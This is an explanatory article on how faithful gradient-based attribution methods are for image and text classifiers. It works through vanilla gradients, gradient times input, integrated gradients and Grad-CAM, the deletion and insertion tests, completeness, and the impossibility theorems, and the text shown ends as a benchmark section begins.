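# Which gradient-based attribution method is most faithful? Vanilla gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM compared

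## What an attribution map is and how its faithfulness is measured

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. A high score should mean that the part mattered a lot to that output. The parts are pixels or small square patches in an image, and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. The set of scores is called an attribution map, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image or text. Researchers use these maps to find out why a model made a mistake, or to check that a model with good test results has not learned to rely on something irrelevant.

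The many attribution methods give different maps for the same prediction. Four common ones start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when an input value changes slightly. Vanilla gradients use that rate as the score, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM combine it with other quantities. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which method is most accurate because nobody has perfect scores to compare the maps with. Researchers therefore test the maps indirectly, mostly by changing the input and measuring how the output changes.

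Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into twenty categories, one of which is "horse". It computes a raw number, called a logit, for each category, and the softmax function turns the twenty logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a photograph of a horse jumping a fence, it might return a probability of 0.90 for "horse". An attribution map for that output has one score per pixel. For a sentence, the map has one score per word. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use the line "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a sentiment model classifies as positive with a probability of 0.78. One method gives the highest scores to "gorgeous" and "seductive", and another gives them to "a" and "movie".

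Gevaert and colleagues describe an attribution method as a function that takes the model, the input and the class and returns one number per input value. The model is included because two classifiers can reach the same answer about the same photograph through different computations, in which case their maps should differ.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most readers will prefer the map that marks "gorgeous" because of what they know about film reviews, but the map is supposed to describe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A faithful attribution map gives high scores to whatever the model used, whether or not a person would point to the same things.

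In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, that performed very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They computed its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and is not one of the four gradient methods. On some horse photographs, the high scores lay away from the horse, in the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried one. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the model's score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

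The map that marked the background was therefore faithful, and a map that outlined the horse would have been wrong about this model. Such a map would have been right about the deep neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested on the same pictures. That network's maps marked the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag left its output virtually unchanged.

A classifier can easily be made to rely on background cues. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. A test that rewards maps for overlapping with the animal would penalise an accurate map of that classifier. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes the same objection to scoring maps against hand-drawn boxes around objects. If a model recognises cars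 partly by the road, a map that correctly marks the road loses points.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether a map is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need the map. Human labels of the "right" evidence don't help either, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones. An improvement in users' decisions also proves little about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more sensible-looking marks would accompany correct answers, yet the marks would have nothing to do with what the model used. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one could do harm. They give the example of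 a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believes it shows how the model made that prediction.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always fail on some input, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. If they are right, which method is most faithful may well depend on the model and task.

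### The removal test

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked their map by cutting out the part of the image with the high scores. The usual measures of faithfulness make this check a standard procedure. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure for colour images, and Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two scores that most later work on images uses.

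The deletion test removes the parts of the input one at a time, for instance by painting them black, from the highest attribution score to the lowest until none remain. It records the model's confidence in the original class on the intact input and after each removal. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of parts removed. A faithful ranking should make confidence collapse early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve when the test starts from a blank or heavily blurred input and restores the top-ranked parts first. Confidence should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

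Suppose a horse classifier is given an image made up of a source tag, a horse, a fence and some sky. Its confidence in "horse" is 0.10 with all four parts removed. The tag adds 0.50, the horse 0.20, the fence 0.10 and the sky nothing, which gives 0.90 for the full image. One attribution map ranks the parts tag, horse, fence, sky. Another map, which looks more plausible, ranks them horse, fence, sky, tag.

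| Parts removed or restored | Tag first: deletion | Tag first: insertion | Horse first: deletion | Horse first: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, one between each pair of neighbouring points. Each strip is a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two points, so the deletion score of the tag-first map is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30. The curve includes the untouched starting image, as in the algorithms in *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The tag-first map scores better on both measures, as it should.

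In this example the contributions of the parts add up, so the two scores carry the same information. Contributions in real models don't combine so neatly. Suppose either the tag or the horse alone were enough for a confidence of 0.90. The rankings tag, horse, fence, sky and tag, fence, sky, horse would then both get an insertion score of 0.80, because restoring the tag is enough to raise the confidence to 0.90. Their deletion scores would be 0.40 and 0.80 respectively, because the confidence drops only after both the tag and the horse are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume that parts of the input contribute independently, but they do not endorse that assumption.

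According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to score better on deletion, and spread-out maps score better on insertion because they bring in more secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion because the first deletion steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image.

Papers compute deletion scores differently. Samek and colleagues report the area over the curve, so higher is better. Gevaert and colleagues average logits, while Petsiuk and colleagues use probabilities. Comparing scores across papers requires checking these details first.

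### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Work on text mostly uses a shorter version of the same test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, take the highest-scored tokens as a set, the rationale r. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

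Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability falls when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name. In the film example, the probability falls from 0.78 to 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, so the sufficiency is 0.06. If it fell to 0.60 (an invented figure) on the remaining words, "a witty movie", the comprehensiveness would be 0.18. Either measure is negative when removing words raises the probability.

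Each measure is a single point on a deletion or insertion curve, so someone must choose how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues propose using the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in that dataset, though not the specific words they marked. They also propose averaging the measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the random ranking

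All these tests share a weakness, which is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with parts blacked out or a review cut down to "gorgeous seductive". The model's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is unfamiliar, and the curve does not show which. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels, close to the share that Samek and colleagues had used. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a more drastic remedy, retraining the model on the altered images.

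The replacement value used for a removed part can make this worse or better, and no choice is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval region is restored onto a plain grey canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they found blur useless, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used a constant value instead.

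A removal test needs a random ranking as a control, because removing parts in random order also damages the input, and a faithful map must do better than that. In the four-part example with additive parts, the average over all orders is 0.50 for both deletion and insertion. Without that average, we couldn't tell that the horse-first map, with 0.60 for deletion and 0.40 for insertion, is worse than chance.

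The control matters just as much with real data. DeYoung and colleagues report that random token scores had a sufficiency of −0.026 on medical trial reports and 0.487 on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. A method with a sufficiency of 0.20 would be worse than chance on the trial reports and much better than chance on the sentence pairs. Samek and colleagues found that vanilla gradient maps did worse than a random ordering on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. With the same classifier, the maps did better than random, at least in the early steps, on pictures similar to the classifier's training data.

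The random ranking also shows whether the test separates good maps from noise. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion on a breast MRI classifier with several replacement values. When they replaced patches with black, random ranking scored 0.355 and the best of six methods scored 0.346, which is almost the same. When they instead removed the patches from the model's internal computation, random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336.

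For text, Basu and Chakraborty draw many random sets of tokens of the same size and count how often the rationale beats them. In their film review example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of random sets when the other words are missing, but 44% when words from other reviews fill the gaps. DeYoung and colleagues report random scores for ERASER, averaged over ten runs, but no significance test, so Basu and Chakraborty's criticism that ERASER lacks a random baseline is not quite fair. Comparing against random rankings also does not cancel every artefact. Random rankings scatter small holes over an image, while a compact map removes one solid block, and a model may react differently to the two.

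Removal scores often rank the same methods differently from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested the consistency of these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for which researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result was 0.48. A ranking from a few images is therefore weak evidence, and even an average over thousands may not hold for the next image.

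### Attention weights

Attention weights can also serve as an attribution map, and they need no gradient. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and many image classifiers, holds a vector of numbers for each token or image patch and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a token's new vector mixes in information from other tokens, and the attention weights are the shares in that mix. They are never negative, and for each receiving token they add up to one. If the position from which the model reads its answer takes 40% of its mix from "gorgeous" and 2% from "a", an attention map marks "gorgeous" as more important. The weights require no extra computation and the model uses them to make its prediction, so some researchers have called attention inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that this claim should be tested like any other. One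 reason to doubt it, given by DeYoung and colleagues, is that earlier processing has already blended the tokens, so a large weight on the position of "gorgeous" is a weight on a mixture of words. Raw attention weights are also not class-specific, so the map is the same whether one wants to know why the review was classified as positive or what evidence there was for negative.

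## How the four gradient methods compute their scores

The four gradient methods are class-specific, unlike raw attention weights, because each starts from the logit of one chosen class. This logit is f(x), where the input x consists of the values x₁ to xₙ, such as the colour values of an image's pixels. The gradient consists of the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input value. Deep learning libraries compute all n derivatives by backpropagation, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however large n is.

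### Vanilla gradients and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed the simplest score in 2013, for image classifiers. It is the size of the derivative:

vanilla gradient score = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains vanilla gradients through a linear approximation. Close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant, whose coefficients are the derivatives. A pixel with red, green and blue values has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of their absolute values. This discards the sign, so the map does not show whether a higher value would raise or lower the logit.

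Gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the input value:

gradient times input score = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input was originally meant to make the maps sharper, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They add that some of the sharpness may come from the input image itself. They justify the multiplication on the grounds that it changes what the score measures. Suppose a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so any extra money should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final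 $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution, which describes the effect of small changes to the present input, and the products a global attribution, which compares the presence of a feature with its absence.

In a removal test, which of the two methods looks faithful can depend on the replacement value. For example, f = 3a + b equals 2.3 when a = 0.1 and b = 2.

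| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 2 |
| Drop in f when 0 replaces the feature | 0.3 | 2 |
| Drop in f when −2 replaces a, or 1.9 replaces b | 6.3 | 0.1 |

With zeros as replacement values, gradient times input predicts both drops exactly, while vanilla gradients rank the wrong feature first. With −2 and 1.9 as replacement values in the same model, vanilla gradients rank the features correctly and gradient times input does not. The results differ because the drop in a linear model is the coefficient times the distance between the feature's value and its replacement. Gradient times input equals this drop when the replacement is zero, while vanilla gradients give the right order when every feature moves the same distance. A removal test that replaces features with zeros therefore favors gradient times input, at least where the network is roughly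 linear.

An input value of zero doesn't necessarily mean black, because most image pipelines rescale the colour values before the network receives them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on eight image classifiers, uses the standard scaling for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under that scaling, zero is the average colour of the collection and a black pixel has a red value of about −2.1. Gradient times input therefore gives a score of zero to any value equal to the average, however much the model relies on it.

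### Saturation and integrated gradients

Vanilla gradients and gradient times input use only the derivative at the input itself, which is uninformative where the output has levelled off. This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-unit network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the derivative is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

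Let f = min(1, a + b) be a function of two features, with a = 2 and b = 0.5. The sum is 2.5, which is above 1, so both derivatives are zero, and vanilla gradients and gradient times input both return (0, 0).

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by averaging the derivative over many inputs. They choose a reference input x′ that stands for "no information", such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input:

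integrated gradients score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

In full, with α running from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the reference input is (0, 0). At a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input, the features are 2α and 0.5α. Their sum is 2.5α, which reaches the ceiling at α = 0.4. Both derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average derivative is 0.4 for each feature. The scores are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for a and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for b.

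Removing one feature at a time gives yet another result. Removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, but removing b leaves it at 1 because a alone is enough to reach the ceiling. On this test, the score of 0.2 for b looks like an error. The score looks more sensible if we start with neither feature, since adding b alone would raise the output to 0.5.

The two integrated gradients scores add up to 1, which is also the difference between the output at the input and at the reference input. This property, completeness, holds for any network that is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

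g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and the right side into the sum of the integrated gradients scores. The corners that ReLU puts into the function don't change this result, because there are only finitely many along a line and single points do not affect an integral.

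Completeness also rules out the failure that saturation causes. If the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, and completeness is a check on whether m is large enough. With m = 4 in the example, only the first point lies below the ceiling, so the average derivative is 0.25 instead of 0.4 and the scores add up to 0.625 instead of 1. With m = 24, they add up to 0.94. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly non-linear.

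### When gradient times input equals integrated gradients

Integrated gradients with a zero reference input equals gradient times input if the network consists only of linear layers and ReLUs, with no bias terms (the constants that most layers add to their outputs). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies the output of every layer by α, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). Hence f(αx) = αf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and cancelling α shows that the derivative is the same at αx as at x. The derivative is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average equals its value at the input. Both methods then give the same scores, which add up to f(x).

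For instance, f = ReLU(2a − b) has no bias term. At (3, 1), its output is 5, its derivatives are 2 and −1, and both methods give scores of 6 and −1. The function min(1, a + b) is not in this class because its ceiling of 1 does not scale with the input.

Ancona and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, ε-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, is equivalent to gradient times input. If the network also has no bias terms, DeepLIFT, a similar method, gives the same scores when its reference input is zero. Most networks do have bias terms, and transformers contain steps such as softmax that are not piecewise linear, so gradient times input and integrated gradients generally differ. The size of the difference depends on how much the derivative varies between zero and the input.

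### Grad-CAM

The three methods so far score the input values directly. Grad-CAM, from a 2017 paper by Selvaraju and colleagues, works on a late layer of an image classifier instead. Such a layer in a convolutional network (one that slides small filters over the image) holds a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Write Aₖ(p) for the value of feature map k at position p, and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map:

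wₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

Grad-CAM score at p = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p))

Finally, the program enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes the map smooth and easy to look at. In several of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues test, the grid is 7 × 7 and the image 224 × 224, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Grad-CAM cannot separate two details within the same cell. The cut-off at zero also hides any evidence against the class.

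Grad-CAM's averaging step can put high scores in the wrong place. Suppose there is only one feature map, with values 4 and 1 at its two positions, and the derivatives of the logit with respect to those values are 0 and 2. The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (4, 1) and marks the first position most strongly, even though a small change in the value there would not affect the logit.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to skip the averaging and multiply place by place:

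HiResCAM score at p = Σₖ Aₖ(p) × ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

This gives (0, 2) in the example. HiResCAM is gradient times input with the feature maps as the input. If a single linear layer computes the logit from the feature maps, the logit is 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 plus a constant, and the HiResCAM scores are the two products in that sum. Draelos and Carin prove this for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, they found that Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and rounder areas than HiResCAM did.

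For many networks, however, the two methods agree. Suppose the network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies one linear layer with weights vₖ:

f = Σₖ vₖ × (1/Z) × Σₚ Aₖ(p) + constant

The derivative with respect to Aₖ(p) is vₖ/Z at every position, so the average, wₖ, is also vₖ/Z. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore compute the same sum, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The example above could not arise in such a network because the derivatives at the two positions would have to be equal. ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many of the experiments, has this ending, so criticisms of Grad-CAM's averaging step do not apply to ResNet-50 results computed at the last layer.

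Even then, the guarantee covers only cells of the feature map. Applying it to pixels requires each cell to depend mainly on the part of the image beneath it. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable for typical convolutional networks, which preserve the spatial layout of the image. It is less safe for a transformer, where attention mixes information between distant patches. To run Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues arrange the patches' vectors in a grid and treat them as feature maps. The standard vision transformer computes the logit from a separate class token, so the patch vectors output by the last block have no effect on the logit, and the logit's derivatives with respect to them are zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the vectors that enter the last block.

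Grad-CAM also uses derivatives only at the actual input, so saturation can affect it too. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by combining the maps from a series of images that run from black to the actual photograph. In one test, the model was given only the 15% of pixels with the highest scores. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the average loss of confidence was 49.5% with Grad-CAM and 48.0% with the integrated version. On ResNet-50, it was 35.8% and 34.5%. These small gains suggest that saturation was not Grad-CAM's main weakness on those photographs.

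### What the methods cost

Nishankar and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 images and averaged over their eight classifiers.

| Method | Score | Backward passes | Mean time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | size of ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1 | 31.9 ms |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1 | 22.1 ms |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average ∂f/∂xᵢ from x′ to x | usually 20 to 300 | 479.6 ms |
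| Grad-CAM | positive part of Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p) | 1, back to the chosen layer | 26.5 ms |

The measured order of the three fast methods means little, because gradient times input cannot require less computation than the gradient it contains. In the same measurements, SmoothGrad took 20.9 ms, less than a single vanilla gradient, even though it computes many gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies, which is meant to reduce the speckle in vanilla gradient maps.

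Integrated gradients took 15 to 22 times as long as the other three methods, but half a second is still little for a single image. By comparison, sliding a patch over the image and running the model at each position took 11 seconds. Adding steps to the path does not necessarily increase the time proportionally, because a graphics processor can handle several inputs at once. On ResNet-50, Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured 11.3 ms for Grad-CAM and 54.8 ms for their integrated version with 20 steps, less than five times as long.

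### Removing one part or several

In the example min(1, a + b), integrated gradients gave (0.8, 0.2) and removal of one feature at a time gave (0.5, 0). Ancona and colleagues found the same disagreement in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and one-at-a-time removal did not. They then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. The ranking from one-at-a-time removal had the larger effect on the output at first, but the ranking from integrated gradients did after about 20 deletions. This is probably because no single pixel in the middle matters much, but filling in many of them would make the digit look less like a zero.

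They defined a property called sensitivity-n to study this systematically. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the features' scores add up to the change in output when all n are replaced with zeros. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference input. When n = 1, each feature's score must equal the drop in output from setting that feature alone to zero.

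No scores can meet both requirements in the example, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. For n = 1 the scores must be 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5, but removing both features lowers the output by 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study have the property for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and that the methods then all give the same scores.

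Because the property cannot hold exactly, they measured how closely it held. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. They averaged this over about a thousand inputs per dataset. They tested gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and one-at-a-time removal. They left out vanilla gradients because their scores have no sign, and Grad-CAM because it applies only to certain networks.

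Removing one feature at a time did best for very small sets of features, as its definition ensures, but its correlation fell as the sets grew in all the experiments. The paper recommends integrated gradients and the two propagation methods for measuring the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect for almost every set size, so the network was in effect linear. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

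A test that removes a few parts of the input may therefore favour a different method from a test that removes many, on the same network. The methods should also differ most where the network is far from linear, which is where each score is hardest to interpret.

### Why completeness does not guarantee faithfulness

Integrated gradients has the strongest mathematical justification of the four methods. The property people cite most often is completeness, which means that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline. This single equation doesn't determine how to divide the difference among the thousands of scores in an image. For example, a map that assigns the entire difference to the top left pixel and zero to the rest is complete for any model and photograph.

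The problem remains even among reasonable procedures. In the example min(1, a + b), restoring a first and then b, and giving each feature the increase it brings, produces the scores (1, 0). The opposite order produces (0.5, 0.5), and the average over the two orders, known as the Shapley value, is (0.75, 0.25). All three are complete, like the (0.8, 0.2) of integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues use further axioms to rule out other methods. A feature that the function ignores should get a score of zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the weighted sum of their scores. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same scores. Two features that play identical roles and have identical values should get equal scores. They argue that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all these axioms among those that add up gradients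 along some fixed path from the reference input.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It then proves uniqueness from four other sets of axioms, one of which strengthens the condition on features with identical roles.

Even a correct uniqueness proof shows only that no other method satisfies the same axioms, not that those axioms capture what a user wants to know. For min(a, b) at (1, 3) with a zero reference, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, because a is always the smaller value along the line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between a and b. Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. Wang and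 colleagues also warn that the axioms may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

#### The reference input

Integrated gradients scores are relative to the reference input, and the axioms do not determine which reference to use. In the linear example f = 3a + b, a zero reference gives scores of 0.3 and 2, while the reference (−2, 1.9) gives 6.3 and 0.1. Both maps are complete, and in each, a score is exactly the drop in output when that input is replaced with its reference value.

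Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black reference image gives every black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, even if the model's output depends on dark spots. For example, let f = 1 − a, where a is the brightness of a pixel. For a black pixel, a = 0 and f = 1. Its score is 0 with a black reference but (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white one, so the map marks it only when the reference is white.

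Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the model's score is close to zero and which carries no signal at all. The first condition alone is too weak, because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the map would then reflect the alterations. For images they suggest black, though they accept that random noise would also qualify. For text they use a vector of zeros in place of each token's vector, which corresponds to no actual word. They justify it by saying that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. These are sensible conventions, but they leave a lot of room, and experiments on images with known relevant pixels show that the choice affects the results. (Text models need one more convention, since each token's vector has many values that someone must combine into one score.)

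#### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) raises a more general objection. It starts from how people use attribution maps. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher value of some feature would help. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis. Both want to infer how the output would change if one feature moved a limited distance from its current value.

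Completeness does not provide this, as three models with a single feature show. If the input is x = 1 and the reference input is 0, completeness forces the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1.

| Model | Between x = 0 and x = 0.9 | From x = 0.9 on | Derivative at 1 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises from 0 to 0.9 | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 1 |
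| B | rises from 0 to 1.1 | falls with slope −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | falls from 1 to 0.9 | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B get the same score, but increasing x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores differ. A user would therefore be wrong to take B's positive score to mean that increasing x raises the output, or C's zero score to mean that x has no effect.

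The main theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any rule a user might apply to the scores to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls. For each behavior, the rule's worst case is its lowest probability of being correct over all models that behave that way. The theorem shows that the two worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

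The result holds under the following conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify.
- The feature can take values in an interval around its present one, and the reference input puts it outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
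- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The third condition is weaker than it may seem, since models B and C have just one bend each. *Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on models that explain themselves through groups of features, therefore undersells the theorem by summarising it as the unsurprising claim that a linear explanation cannot capture a highly complex model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for the very simple functions axⁿ − x, with the number a drawn at random. At x = 1 and for suitable reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the actual slope in at least a quarter of cases. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that ordinary attribution fails on some extremely simple functions with a single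 group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

The theorem does not apply to vanilla gradients because they do not depend on a reference input. Signed gradients distinguish model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too, for example because of saturation.

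They also checked whether trained networks behave as badly as the constructed ones. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then measured how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Vanilla gradients were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but on the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing. The experiments therefore support the warning about integrated gradients but give no reason to prefer vanilla gradients for images.

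One alternative is to query the model directly, for example to test whether a 5% change to ten pixels of a watermark moves the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the cases where it does, with no false alarms, if the model's output changes by at most 1 per unit of input. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is practical only for narrow questions.

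The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete, or gradient times input in ordinary networks. Gradient times input is complete in networks without bias terms, but the third condition fails there because the output changes linearly along the line from zero to the input. The theorems also concern worst cases over a class of models, and training may tend to produce models on which the scores are more informative.

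A removal test replaces a feature altogether instead of changing it slightly, and this difference matters most for the experiments that follow. In the one-feature models, the integrated gradients score f(1) − f(0) does not help predict the effect of small changes, but it exactly equals the drop in output when the reference value replaces the feature. Integrated gradients could therefore fail the tests of Bilodeau and colleagues and still get a good deletion score, especially when the replacement value matches the reference input.

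## Deleting and inserting pixels: eleven methods on photographs and medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the deletion and insertion tests to eleven attribution methods, including vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not gradient times input. The other eight are five variants of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion. Guided backpropagation computes vanilla gradients but blocks negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Occlusion covers one small square of the image at a time and records the drop in confidence.

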